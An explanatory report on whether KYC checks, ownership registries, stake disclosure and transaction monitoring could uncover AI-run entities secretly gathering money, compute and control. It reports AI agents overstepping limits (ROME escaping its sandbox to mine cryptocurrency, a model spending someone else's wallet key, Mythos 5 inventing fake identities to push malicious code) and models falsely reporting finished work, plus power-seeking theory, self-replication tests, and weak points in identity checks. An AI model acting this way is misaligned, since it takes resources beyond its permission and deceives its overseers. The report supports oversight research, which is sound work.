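# Could financial surveillance reveal AI-run entities that secretly gather money, computing power and control?

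## What is to be found, and the tools finance already has

Governments, and the private firms they enlist, use financial surveillance to find out who holds money, who controls companies and where payments go. Banks check identity documents, companies name their owners to a registry, investors disclose large stakes, and compliance staff send the authorities confidential reports about suspicious payments. Legislators wrote most of these duties with money launderers, tax evaders, terrorist financiers and market manipulators in mind. Finding software that gathers money and influence without outsiders noticing became another possible use in 2026, when millions of people began letting software shop and fill in forms for them.

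An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as paying or signing up for services, with little human direction. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) contrasts a chatbot, which helps someone draft an email, with an agent, which can receive the message, work out a reply and send it. Philosophers often use a narrower definition. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), an artificial agent has goals in the world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A bank cannot inspect a customer's beliefs, let alone a program's, so the first definition, which is based on behaviour, is the practical one for finance.

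An AI-run entity is an account, company or group of companies whose decisions are made in practice by one or more AI agents, whoever owns it on paper. Official records will nearly always list a person or another company, because the law generally does not let software own property or sit on a board. Covert accumulation means gathering money, computing power or control while hiding either the amount or who directs it. Computing power, or "compute", means the processors, owned or rented, on which AI systems run. The search is for entities that are both AI-run and covert, which excludes a firm that openly automates its trading and a tycoon who hides a fortune behind shell companies.

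### Four stories that fit one bank statement

A hypothetical small company opens a bank account in March. By autumn it has accounts at four banks, rents more servers every month and owns minority stakes in three of its suppliers. An AI agent placed every order. There are at least four possible explanations for this record.

In the simplest case, the owner asked for growth and the agent is producing it within the owner's instructions. If anyone is hiding the size of the holdings, it is the owner, who is therefore the person to look for.

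Another possibility is that a human criminal is using agents to open accounts, move stolen money and answer the bank's questions. Existing rules are designed to catch this kind of criminal, and there is still a person to arrest, even though agents make the crime cheaper and let one person run far more accounts.

The agent may instead be exceeding its instructions. For example, an owner who may be honest asks for a cheaper hosting contract, and the agent also opens accounts and buys shares because those steps help. The owner could stop the agent after finding out.

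In the hardest case, no human is effectively in charge. The registered owner may have died or lost interest, or may sign whatever arrives in return for a monthly fee. The owner may also be a synthetic identity, an invented person with a mix of real and forged details. Nobody who could stop the AI agent is watching it. An agent that exceeds its instructions ends up in this situation if its owner stops watching it.

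Banks already have trouble telling these stories apart. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reports that large American banks have found outside agents working inside customer accounts, generally because the customer had handed over the login details. Some agents contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the user's instructions. One executive said it was hard to distinguish one agent from another, and to know whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had got in by itself. The sources are unnamed, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The report is therefore better evidence that many banks cannot see whose decision an agent is carrying out than of how much runaway software exists.

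### Why an agent might accumulate anything

An owner has obvious reasons to want more money, but an AI agent might also seek it without being asked. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that whatever an agent's final goal, it is more likely to succeed if it stays in operation, keeps that goal unchanged and acquires resources. Agents with very different final goals should therefore converge on the same intermediate ones, a tendency called instrumental convergence.

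Tarsney turns the idea into a theorem. He describes a situation by the set of gambles an agent can choose from, where a gamble assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. The agent's goals are drawn at random, in a way that favours no outcome in advance and rules out no pattern of preferences, and the agent maximises its expected success. If situation A offers every gamble that situation B offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose A, though not certain to, since the extra gambles may be of no use to it. If A widens the range in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1, because whatever gamble it would have picked in B, A contains one that moves a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach A. Tarsney gives money, energy and compute as examples of resources that widen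 the range in this way, with the caveat that treating them as useful for any goal involves considerable idealisation.

The theorem is also limited because most real choices increase an agent's power in some ways and reduce it in others. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it give any one outcome a probability of one half and leaves each of the others at one sixth. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should choose the first option, which guarantees success, whereas the second would give it a five-sixths chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a one-half chance instead of one third. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal therefore cannot say which option gives it more power. Tarsney concludes that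 convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict rather little in a crowded world where even the strongest cannot hope for that, which is the world financial regulators work in.

The main objection is about motive. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the argument tends to conflate: that certain things would help agents reach their goals, that agents will therefore pursue those things, and that they will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first claim does not imply the second. Money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law, so would not necessarily rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Likewise, an agent might find resources useful and still decline to take them. Thorstad adds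 that today's language models understand moral reasons fairly well. GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it gave the right reasons.

Tarsney, answering earlier work by Thorstad and by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, grants that an agent might be averse to power in itself. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction, so on balance the observer should still expect a tilt towards power. Thorstad's paper contains the natural objection that agents don't get their values at random. Developers train them, and someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her did not come close to preferring the opposite. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Tarsney's result assumes ignorance of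 the agent's preferences, and Tarsney allows that real agents may turn out to have values that put them off seeking power.

Financial supervisors can leave much of this dispute unresolved. Thorstad criticizes the catastrophic claim, but supervisors have reason to care about accumulation at a far smaller scale, just as they care about a concealed stake in one company. Accumulation also does not have to begin with a defect. Joseph Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that systems with unproblematic objectives have incentives to seek some forms of power too, though their objectives can encode which forms are acceptable. The convergence argument gives supervisors a reason to search beyond agents whose owners told them to get rich, since an agent with a dull task may collect resources as well. ROME, an agent from an Alibaba-backed team, seems to have done this when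 it tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without any instruction to, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026).

The argument is weaker on concealment. The best-known suggestion is that training may favour agents that seek power discreetly or where monitoring is thin, if developers penalise power-seeking whenever they notice it but its useful results still earn rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) presents this as a possibility. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not establish how often it operates.

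### What agents can already spend

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on September 8, 2026. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, according to the company's earnings call (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask the payment processor Stripe to raise credit limits because volumes were higher than either company had expected. Muse can also negotiate for its user, and Ortutay lists setting up a new business among the long-term goals it can take on.

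OpenAI launched its equivalent, Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened Dots to those paying $20 and extended it to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). A Dot's abilities depend on which accounts its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that a Dot can help build a website for a side business, then keep looking for customers as the business grows.

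For now, OpenAI and Meta both require a person to approve each purchase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that users of the payment feature OpenAI released in November register a card once. Before each purchase, they review the items and the total and approve them with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan, which leaves a record of what the agent had permission to buy. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. Meta says that every Muse purchase needs a separate approval, even if the shopper has saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to the agent entirely and set limits by amount, category or period.

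An agent that logs in with its owner's password leaves no such trail, and banks have responded by restricting agents' access. The broker Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to enter client accounts (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Mills found that Morgan Stanley does the same, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi impose restrictions, and that most banks allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money. Several executives told Mills that banks cannot keep refusing all agents, because customers will want to use them.

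None of this is secret accumulation, since the purchases are around two hundred dollars and a human approves each one. They matter because they make agents ordinary. A bank could once have treated any sign of automation in a personal account as a sign of fraud, but millions of honest customers will soon show the same signs.

### Four families of rules

Under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, a bank must collect identifying details from anyone opening an account, verify them, keep them up to date and understand roughly what the account is for. In the United States, the minimum for an individual is a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. The information mostly stays with the bank. Supervisors inspect whether the bank does the checks properly, and investigators can demand a particular file, but no official reads every new file.

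When a customer is a company, ownership rules require it to name its beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control it, to its bank, a government registry or both. In Britain, a company must tell Companies House, the registrar, about anyone who holds more than 25% of its shares or votes or otherwise has significant influence or control over it, and the public can look up the names. The rules are meant to reveal who is behind a nominee, a person or company that holds an asset or office in name only, on someone else's behalf.

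Market rules require large positions to be disclosed and related holdings to be added together. An investor who acquires more than 5% of the voting shares of a company listed in the United States must file a public report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator. Many other countries have similar thresholds, some of them lower. Because an investor could otherwise split a stake among friends, the law counts holders who coordinate, or "act in concert", as one. Reporting is less public in futures markets, where brokers report their customers' large positions to the futures regulator, which adds up the accounts under common control.

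Transaction monitoring begins once an account is open. Banks and some other businesses use software to check their customers' payments, and staff examine what it flags. If a payment still looks suspicious, the firm sends a suspicious activity report (SAR) to a national financial intelligence unit, which is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in the United States and part of the National Crime Agency in Britain. The firm must not tell the customer about the report. A SAR is a tip that proves nothing by itself, and its value depends on whether an investigator pursues it.

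### A human at the end of the chain

All four families assume that enough investigation will lead to a human who makes the decisions. Registries build this assumption into their definition of a beneficial owner, and banks build it into their terms, most of which require customers to log in themselves. At a conference in June 2026, two industry leaders said that fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). Proposals for "know your agent" checks, which would establish which agent is acting and for whom, are meant to address this gap.

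In one version of the earlier example, the small company with four banks and a growing bill for servers has no human in effective charge. Its director has not made a decision since April, but she is a real person with a real passport, so the company has passed the identity check. She owns all the shares, as the registry correctly records. The company's stake in each listed supplier is 4%, below the disclosure threshold. Every payment buys a genuine service at the market price, and the taxes are up to date, so the monitoring software has nothing to flag.

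Her case also shows a second assumption, that there is wrongdoing to find. Identification, ownership and monitoring rules exist mainly to find crime, and an investigator who finds none closes the file. Stake disclosure is a partial exception because it depends on the size of the stake, even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. That makes it the closest existing model for the problem, but it covers only shares in listed companies, and an agent can gather cash, compute and private firms without buying any. Each tool should therefore be judged by whether it can reveal who is really deciding, and how much they have gathered, when the named human exists and every step was legal.

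## How an AI-run entity could gather money, compute and control

The company with the inactive director paid for everything with income from ordinary sales. An AI-run entity could also gather resources in other ways, each of which leaves evidence with different people.

| Route | Trace it leaves | Who has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Earned income | Customer payments, invoices, tax returns | Banks, payment processors, online marketplaces, tax authorities |
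| Trading | Orders, trades, balances | Brokers and exchanges |
| Theft and fraud | Missing money, complaints | Victims, their banks, the police |
| Diverted compute | Unexplained processor use, odd network traffic, higher bills | The owner of the machines and its cloud provider |
| Cryptocurrency wallets | Transfers between coded addresses | Anyone who reads the public ledger; exchanges that swap coins for ordinary money |
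| Hired humans | Fees, messages, contracts | The workers, hiring platforms, banks |
| Shares | Entries in the share register, votes | The company, brokers, and the market regulator above a threshold |
| Debt | Loan agreements, claims on assets | Lender and borrower; public registers for many secured loans |
| Management | Instructions, approvals, software logs | The company itself and the agent's supplier |

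Theft is the easiest of these to notice because victims see that money is missing and report it, while earned income is probably the hardest because satisfied customers have no reason to report anything.

An agent can act in the physical world by hiring people. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe RentAHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks, and worry that agents could become employers on a large scale. For an investigator, a hired person is a witness who has the messages and may have an idea of who gave the orders.

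An AI agent could control a company without owning it. A majority shareholder can replace the board, but a lender can have nearly as much influence over a company short of cash, by demanding repayment or attaching conditions to an extension. The cheapest route is through management, where an agent needs no capital if the managers routinely approve whatever it recommends. Outsiders would see the same directors, shareholders and bank signatories as before, and would need the company's internal logs to learn that nobody had overruled the agent for a year.

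### Wallets that need only a key

Software cannot open a bank account because it has no legal identity, but it can use a cryptocurrency wallet, which needs only a private key. The key is a long secret number that authorises transfers, and any person or program that has it can spend the money. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that this lets agents cause kinds of harm that they could not cause with ordinary payment accounts. On most blockchains, no institution can freeze an address or reverse a transfer, and addresses carry no names. A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, can keep running after its creator has gone. It can also guarantee that strangers are paid for their work, so an agent can find collaborators who have no reason to trust it. Because coins are easy to swap for goods, services and compute, Marino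 and Juels would count access to coins alone as a dangerous capability and test for it before release.

Marino and Juels's argument is more convincing about stopping an agent than about finding one. The ledgers of Bitcoin and Ethereum are public, so anyone can see how much an address contains and which addresses sent it money. A very large sum at one address is therefore conspicuous, even if its owner is unknown. A bank, by contrast, knows its customer's name, but almost nobody else can see the balance. Spreading cryptocurrency over many addresses makes the total harder to see, and Marino and Juels note that some services exist to obscure the trail.

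Coin owners are usually identified when they change coins into ordinary money at an exchange, since many exchanges must check who their customers are. The issuers of stablecoins, tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze tokens. Marino and Juels consider these controls useful but imperfect, because some exchanges and issuers enforce them poorly. An agent that can pay its suppliers in stablecoins may not need an exchange.

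Such payments became easier to arrange during 2026. In June, the exchange Coinbase released a product that lets AI assistants trade cryptocurrency and move money (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). By November, agents could receive, transfer and spend funds on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base*). The rival blockchain Solana had gone further, with new tools that let agents trade, pay for services and buy computing power without asking a human to approve every step (Faisal, 2026, *Solana Launches solana.ai, Letting AI Agents Trade, Pay and Buy Compute*). Banks turn such agents away, and *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon also blocks agents that can pay this way.

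Agents have already held substantial sums, though openly. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an agent whose wallet contained a novelty token called GOAT, which it promoted online until the holding was worth over $1 million. Such agents may be quite bad at keeping their money. AIxbt, another agent they describe, sent an attacker about $100,000 in Ethereum's currency after the attacker slipped it a malicious command.

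### What ROME did

ROME, an agent built by an Alibaba-backed team, mined cryptocurrency in the best-documented case of an agent taking resources without instruction. The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. ROME was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how it got out.

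Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn new coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the engineers compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

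The agent had opened a remote-access channel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone get around the filters on incoming traffic. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining, which raised the team's costs and exposed it to legal trouble. The task prompts hadn't asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them. The team called them "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning, and concluded that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". In response, the team built training examples in which an otherwise routine task contains a security trap and the example solution avoids it.

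"Instrumental" may be too strong a word. The account does not include the amount mined or a wallet, or show the agent using any proceeds. An agent that tried many commands during training and found mining by chance could have left similar logs. The case is good evidence that an agent can divert compute without instruction, but weaker evidence that the agent was seeking money for some purpose.

Financial controls did not help catch the agent. Mining produces coins without a customer, so there was no payment for a bank to examine. A bank would have become involved only if someone had later sold the coins. The cost appeared in the team's own computing bill. The firewall could raise an alert because the agent was misusing someone else's machines, and the owner's security staff were watching the traffic. An agent that bought the same processor time with its own money would have left far fewer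 clues.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, made a similar discovery on July 28, 2026, and the first clue was again network traffic. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

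Another incident, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, did involve a wallet. One of the company's internal research models ran out of test tokens during a coding task, searched 362 wallet addresses and used someone else's private key to pay for the rest of its work, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026). The tokens belonged to a practice version of Ethereum and had no market value, but OpenAI classified the act as unauthorised use. The reason for taking them is much clearer than in ROME's case, since the model needed them to finish its task.

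### Tests of the separate skills

These incidents came to light by accident, so they are a poor measure of what agents can do when they try. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, was an early attempt to measure this systematically. The researchers identified four abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet and keep running: obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money and compute, installing itself on new machines, and keeping its access to them. They divided these into 86 tasks in 20 families, and used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible.

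The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 counting only the hardest variants. The scoring was generous, since a model needed only one success in ten attempts to solve a task. Models did well at obtaining compute by navigating cloud providers' websites and renting machines of a suitable size. They also handled cryptocurrency transactions well and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But every model failed a simple KYC check that required a fabricated identity. AISI concluded that agents without human helpers would face significant barriers in traditional finance, though it expected better image generators to improve results on the KYC check substantially.

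Some failures may have come from reluctance, so the scores could understate the models' ability. Models sometimes skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or reported finishing tasks without having done anything.

AISI published newer results in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, whereas two models from summer 2025 succeeded over 60% of the time. Models were still better at obtaining money and compute than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It also cautioned, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try. The institute also examined over 1,000 public software connectors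 that link AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new connectors increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data.

Later tests suggest that the harder stages have become much easier. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent could take over a test server and set up a working AI model on it. Leaving out refusals, the success rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The servers were easy targets, each with a single flaw and no further defences. An agent that steals its compute does not need to pass an identity check or pay a supplier, so financial records will not show the acquisition.

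According to Air and colleagues, a 2024 analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treated agents that can acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

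### When an agent can pay its own way

An agent that steals compute depends on the owner not noticing. One that earns enough to rent it can last longer, and Qu and colleagues state the condition for this precisely. Over some period, such as a week, expected revenue must at least equal operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Here E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are for running the AI model, using outside tools and services, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. An agent with a positive expected surplus but no savings can still run out of money in one bad week, so Qu and colleagues have the agent keep a reserve.

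Two figures in their paper allow a rough calculation at early-2026 prices. The Chinese developer MiniMax put the cost of running its M2.5 model at about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. The builder of a blogging agent reported that it had published over 2,000 posts and earned about $200 within a week. An agent with that income and running cost would have $32 left for tools, servers, fees and retries. If failed attempts added a fifth to the model bill, they would cost $33.60 and the agent would lose money. If it could earn the same $200 in half the hours, it would have $116 left before the other costs. The two figures come from different systems, and the income is one person's anecdote, so the calculation mainly shows how thin the margin can be and how much a cheaper model would widen it.

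Breaking even only keeps the agent running. With a surplus of $32 a week, it would need about six years to save $10,000. A thousand copies with the same surplus would together save $32,000 a week, but they would compete for the same readers and advertisers, so each would probably earn less. Every copy would also need somewhere to receive its money.

In Qu and colleagues' scheme, an agent that covers its own costs but runs on one host still stops when the host closes its account, however much money it has. To persist, it must start new copies faster than others can shut them down. The researchers expect early versions to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a cut, because developers will want the profit. In those cases, tracing the payments would lead to a human beneficiary.

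### Is a large hidden fortune plausible?

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI-run entity could secretly gather money, compute and control. ROME's mining was discovered, OpenAI's model took worthless tokens, and Terminal of Truths made its million in public. Qu and colleagues themselves accept that self-sufficiency is hard in the near term. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, in which leading agents successfully completed about 2.5% of the work. They also note that small errors build up over long jobs. Secrecy also gets harder as an entity grows. A company with $50 million deals with more banks, suppliers, auditors and tax officials than one with $50,000, and any of them might ask to meet the person in charge.

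However, the evidence about ability is going out of date quickly. The freelance results are over a year old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months of its assessment. The record of incidents is also biased, because it contains only cases that someone caught or that nobody tried to hide. Qu and colleagues add that an agent could survive on one narrow line of profitable work and shut down between jobs.

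The need for a human identity is a serious obstacle only for an agent working alone, because an agent that runs a real business can use the business owner's identity. Size is also less of a problem for such a business, because auditors check whether the accounts are accurate and have no duty to find out whether a human made the decisions.

An agent therefore still seems unlikely to build a large fortune in secret if it starts with nothing and works alone, mainly because so many things would have to go right for so long. An agent operating behind a real person's name would need only to be good at business and to have an owner who doesn't look closely. If agents secretly build up large holdings soon, they will probably use accounts belonging to people who have passed every identity check.

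## Finding out who is behind an account

When a bank opens an account, it must verify that the person named in the application exists and is the one applying. Many banks now do this through a phone app in a few minutes. The evidence can be very good, but it only shows who applied, and someone or something else may be running the account six months later.

### The check, step by step

The bank compares the personal details an applicant enters with outside records such as credit files. A match shows only that the records contain someone with those details. The applicant may be a thief who bought them, or the person may not exist. American fraudsters build synthetic identities by combining a real Social Security number, often a child's, with an invented name and birthday, and then applying for credit. The first lender will probably refuse, but the application can prompt a credit bureau to open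 a file, and the next bank that checks will find a matching record.

Next, the applicant photographs a passport or driving licence. Software examines the layout, the fonts and the rows of characters at the foot of a passport's photo page, which include check digits calculated from the passport number and dates. Check digits catch typing errors but do little to stop a forger, because the formula is public. The chip in a modern passport is much stronger evidence, because the issuing state has signed its contents cryptographically and any change invalidates the signature. Most phones can read the chip, but a successful reading proves only that a genuine passport was next to the phone.

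The applicant then records a short video. Software compares the face with the photograph on the document and checks that it is a live face rather than a mask or a printed picture, for example by prompting the applicant to turn their head. This works only if the video comes from the camera. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera feed with a recorded or generated video.

The bank also checks the name against lists of people under sanctions and lists of politicians and officials, who require extra care because of the risk of bribery. An invented name will normally pass, but an honest customer who shares a name with someone on a list may wait days for an explanation.

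The bank uses all this to give the customer a risk rating. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants banks to examine risky customers more closely than safe ones. It calls this the risk-based approach. Banks usually base a high rating on the customer's country, line of business and expected payments. A company that sells ordinary services in a low-risk country will get a low rating, whether a person or an AI runs it.

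The bank later reviews the customer's file, more often if the customer is risky. The review may be only a questionnaire, which an AI agent with access to the customer's email could fill in. In February 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) stopped requiring American banks to identify a company's owners every time the company opens a new account, according to NASCUS's *FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters and Summaries*, a list kept by an association of credit union supervisors.

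Logging in is a separate test, and a correct password proves only that some person or program has it. Gorelov, in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, argues that banks may have to link every agent to a verified customer. That would help when the customer admits to using an agent. The company with the inactive director could leave its agent out of its file, and everything else in the file would be true.

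### Whether firms ask at all

These steps don't help if the firm skips them. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman measured how often that happens by posing as customers. They asked corporate service providers, businesses that set up companies for a fee, for shell companies, which do no business of their own but can hold bank accounts and property. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. They randomly varied the consultant's nationality and the wording, so that some customers looked harmless and others looked like corrupt officials or terrorist financiers.

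In 48% of replies, providers did not ask for proper identification (a certified copy of an identity document), including 22% in which they asked for no document at all. One provider offered a customer with the terrorist profile an anonymous company for an extra $25. Telling providers about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, but offering them extra money to skip the rules made them much less likely to demand certified documents. Providers in tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

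The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the two rounds:

| Response, as a share of all approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for a certified identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
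| Asked for no identity document | 8.7% | 10% |

The second round used a different pool of providers, found through a more thorough search, so the small decline may not be real. But a decade of new rules on company transparency had produced no visible improvement.

The "Dodgy Shopping Count", calculated from the last row, is the average number of providers a customer must approach before one offers an untraceable company. It was about 11 in the first round and 10 in the second. If each approach has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one offer after n approaches is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after ten emails and 96% after thirty. Writing thirty emails might take a person a day, but an AI agent could do it in minutes, so a failure rate that was tolerable when customers had to contact providers themselves now leaves much less protection.

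The emailed offers might not have led to working companies. BYU News, the news service of Brigham Young University, notes that the experiments involved no actual transactions, and a provider might have asked for a passport before taking the money. Encouragingly, in several countries that regulate corporate service providers, nearly all of those that replied asked for identity documents. Regulation can evidently get firms to ask, but an emailed enquiry could not test whether they would recognise a forgery.

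For their study of banks, the same three researchers registered a dozen real shell companies in places including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands and Papua New Guinea. An early draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), describes sending 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks and getting replies to 22.7% of them. Risk probably doesn't explain most of the silence, since roughly three quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless test enquiry.

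Banks refused more often when the company demanded secrecy or came from Pakistan, an origin the researchers used as a signal of terrorist financing. But they did not respond to such customers with stricter identity checks, as the risk-based approach requires. They treated a company that reported $30 million of business much the same as one that reported $500,000. The team had asked 116 scholars for predictions, and they expected far larger differences. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the published version, concludes that banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. The researchers suggest that large organisations follow fixed scripts instead of judging each case. An agent that learns to satisfy such a script once could probably do so many times, and an unusual customer would attract little extra attention.

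For about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents, a copy of the representative's passport would have been enough, and no document from the company's real owner was required. This may be the most important result for AI-run entities, because a bank that accepts a representative's passport can verify it correctly without learning who owns the company.

### Papers and faces made by software

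Software can now produce most of what a customer must submit for a remote identity check, including a picture of a passport and a video of the matching face turning its head. FinCEN warned in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI. Criminals had altered or generated pictures of identity documents and combined them with stolen or invented personal details. Some opened accounts this way and used them to receive the proceeds of other frauds. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they looked again at documents they had already accepted.

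The alert is good evidence that the method works, but not of how often it works, because banks can report only the fakes they notice. Vendors of detection software publish steep growth rates for fakes, but they base these on data from their own customers, and they profit when people are alarmed about the problem.

There is less evidence that an AI agent could pass such a check by itself. Every model failed the identity check in the RepliBench tests, but those results date from April 2025, so they offer little reassurance in late 2026.

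An AI agent has since invented people on its own initiative, though it didn't need identity documents for them. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in its July 2026 incident, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual filters against cyber misuse. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer caught the malicious code and refused, according to an AISI statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI replayed the scenario for an investigation published in October and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

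The incident is evidence that a model may invent extra people when they would help. An entity that wanted to look like ten small investors instead of one large one would have the same reason to invent people. But many websites give an account to anyone with an email address, so the incident isn't evidence that Mythos 5 could have fooled a bank.

### Accounts with a genuine owner

An AI-run entity doesn't need a fake identity if a real person will lend it an account. Criminals already recruit "money mules", people who receive and pass on money through their own accounts. Some mules sell their login details, and others believe they have taken a legitimate job handling payments. North Korean IT workers have used borrowed identities to get remote jobs abroad. In each case, the account holder can honestly pass an identity check before handing over control. A bank may notice the handover if the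 customer's device, location or habits suddenly change, but such changes are becoming a less reliable sign as honest customers connect AI shopping agents.

Nominees provide the same service to companies. Findley and colleagues explain that a professional nominee may be a director of hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them. Someone who has never met a client is unlikely to notice that the client is software. AI agents can already hire people through online platforms, so they could find a nominee without a human accomplice who understands the plan.

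### Wallets without a customer file

A self-custodied (or unhosted) wallet is a cryptocurrency wallet whose user keeps the private key instead of leaving it with an exchange. Users don't have to apply for one, so regulators can reach these wallets only when their users deal with a bank or an exchange.

FinCEN proposed in December 2020 to make more use of those points of contact. Banks and exchanges would have had to keep records of customers' dealings above $3,000 with self-custodied wallets and report those above $10,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026). They would also have had to collect identity data about the other party. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the government was extending ordinary banking surveillance to cryptocurrency and undermining users' anonymity.

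FinCEN (2026) announced on October 5 that it was withdrawing this wallet proposal and another on mixers, which pool many users' coins and pay them out again so that outsiders cannot easily trace them. It cited the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and the aim of making digital-asset rules fit for purpose. The wallet proposal had been dormant for some time, and Troutman Pepper's *FinCEN Officially Withdraws Know-Your-Customer Rule for Non-Custodial Crypto Wallets* had already reported its withdrawal in August 2024.

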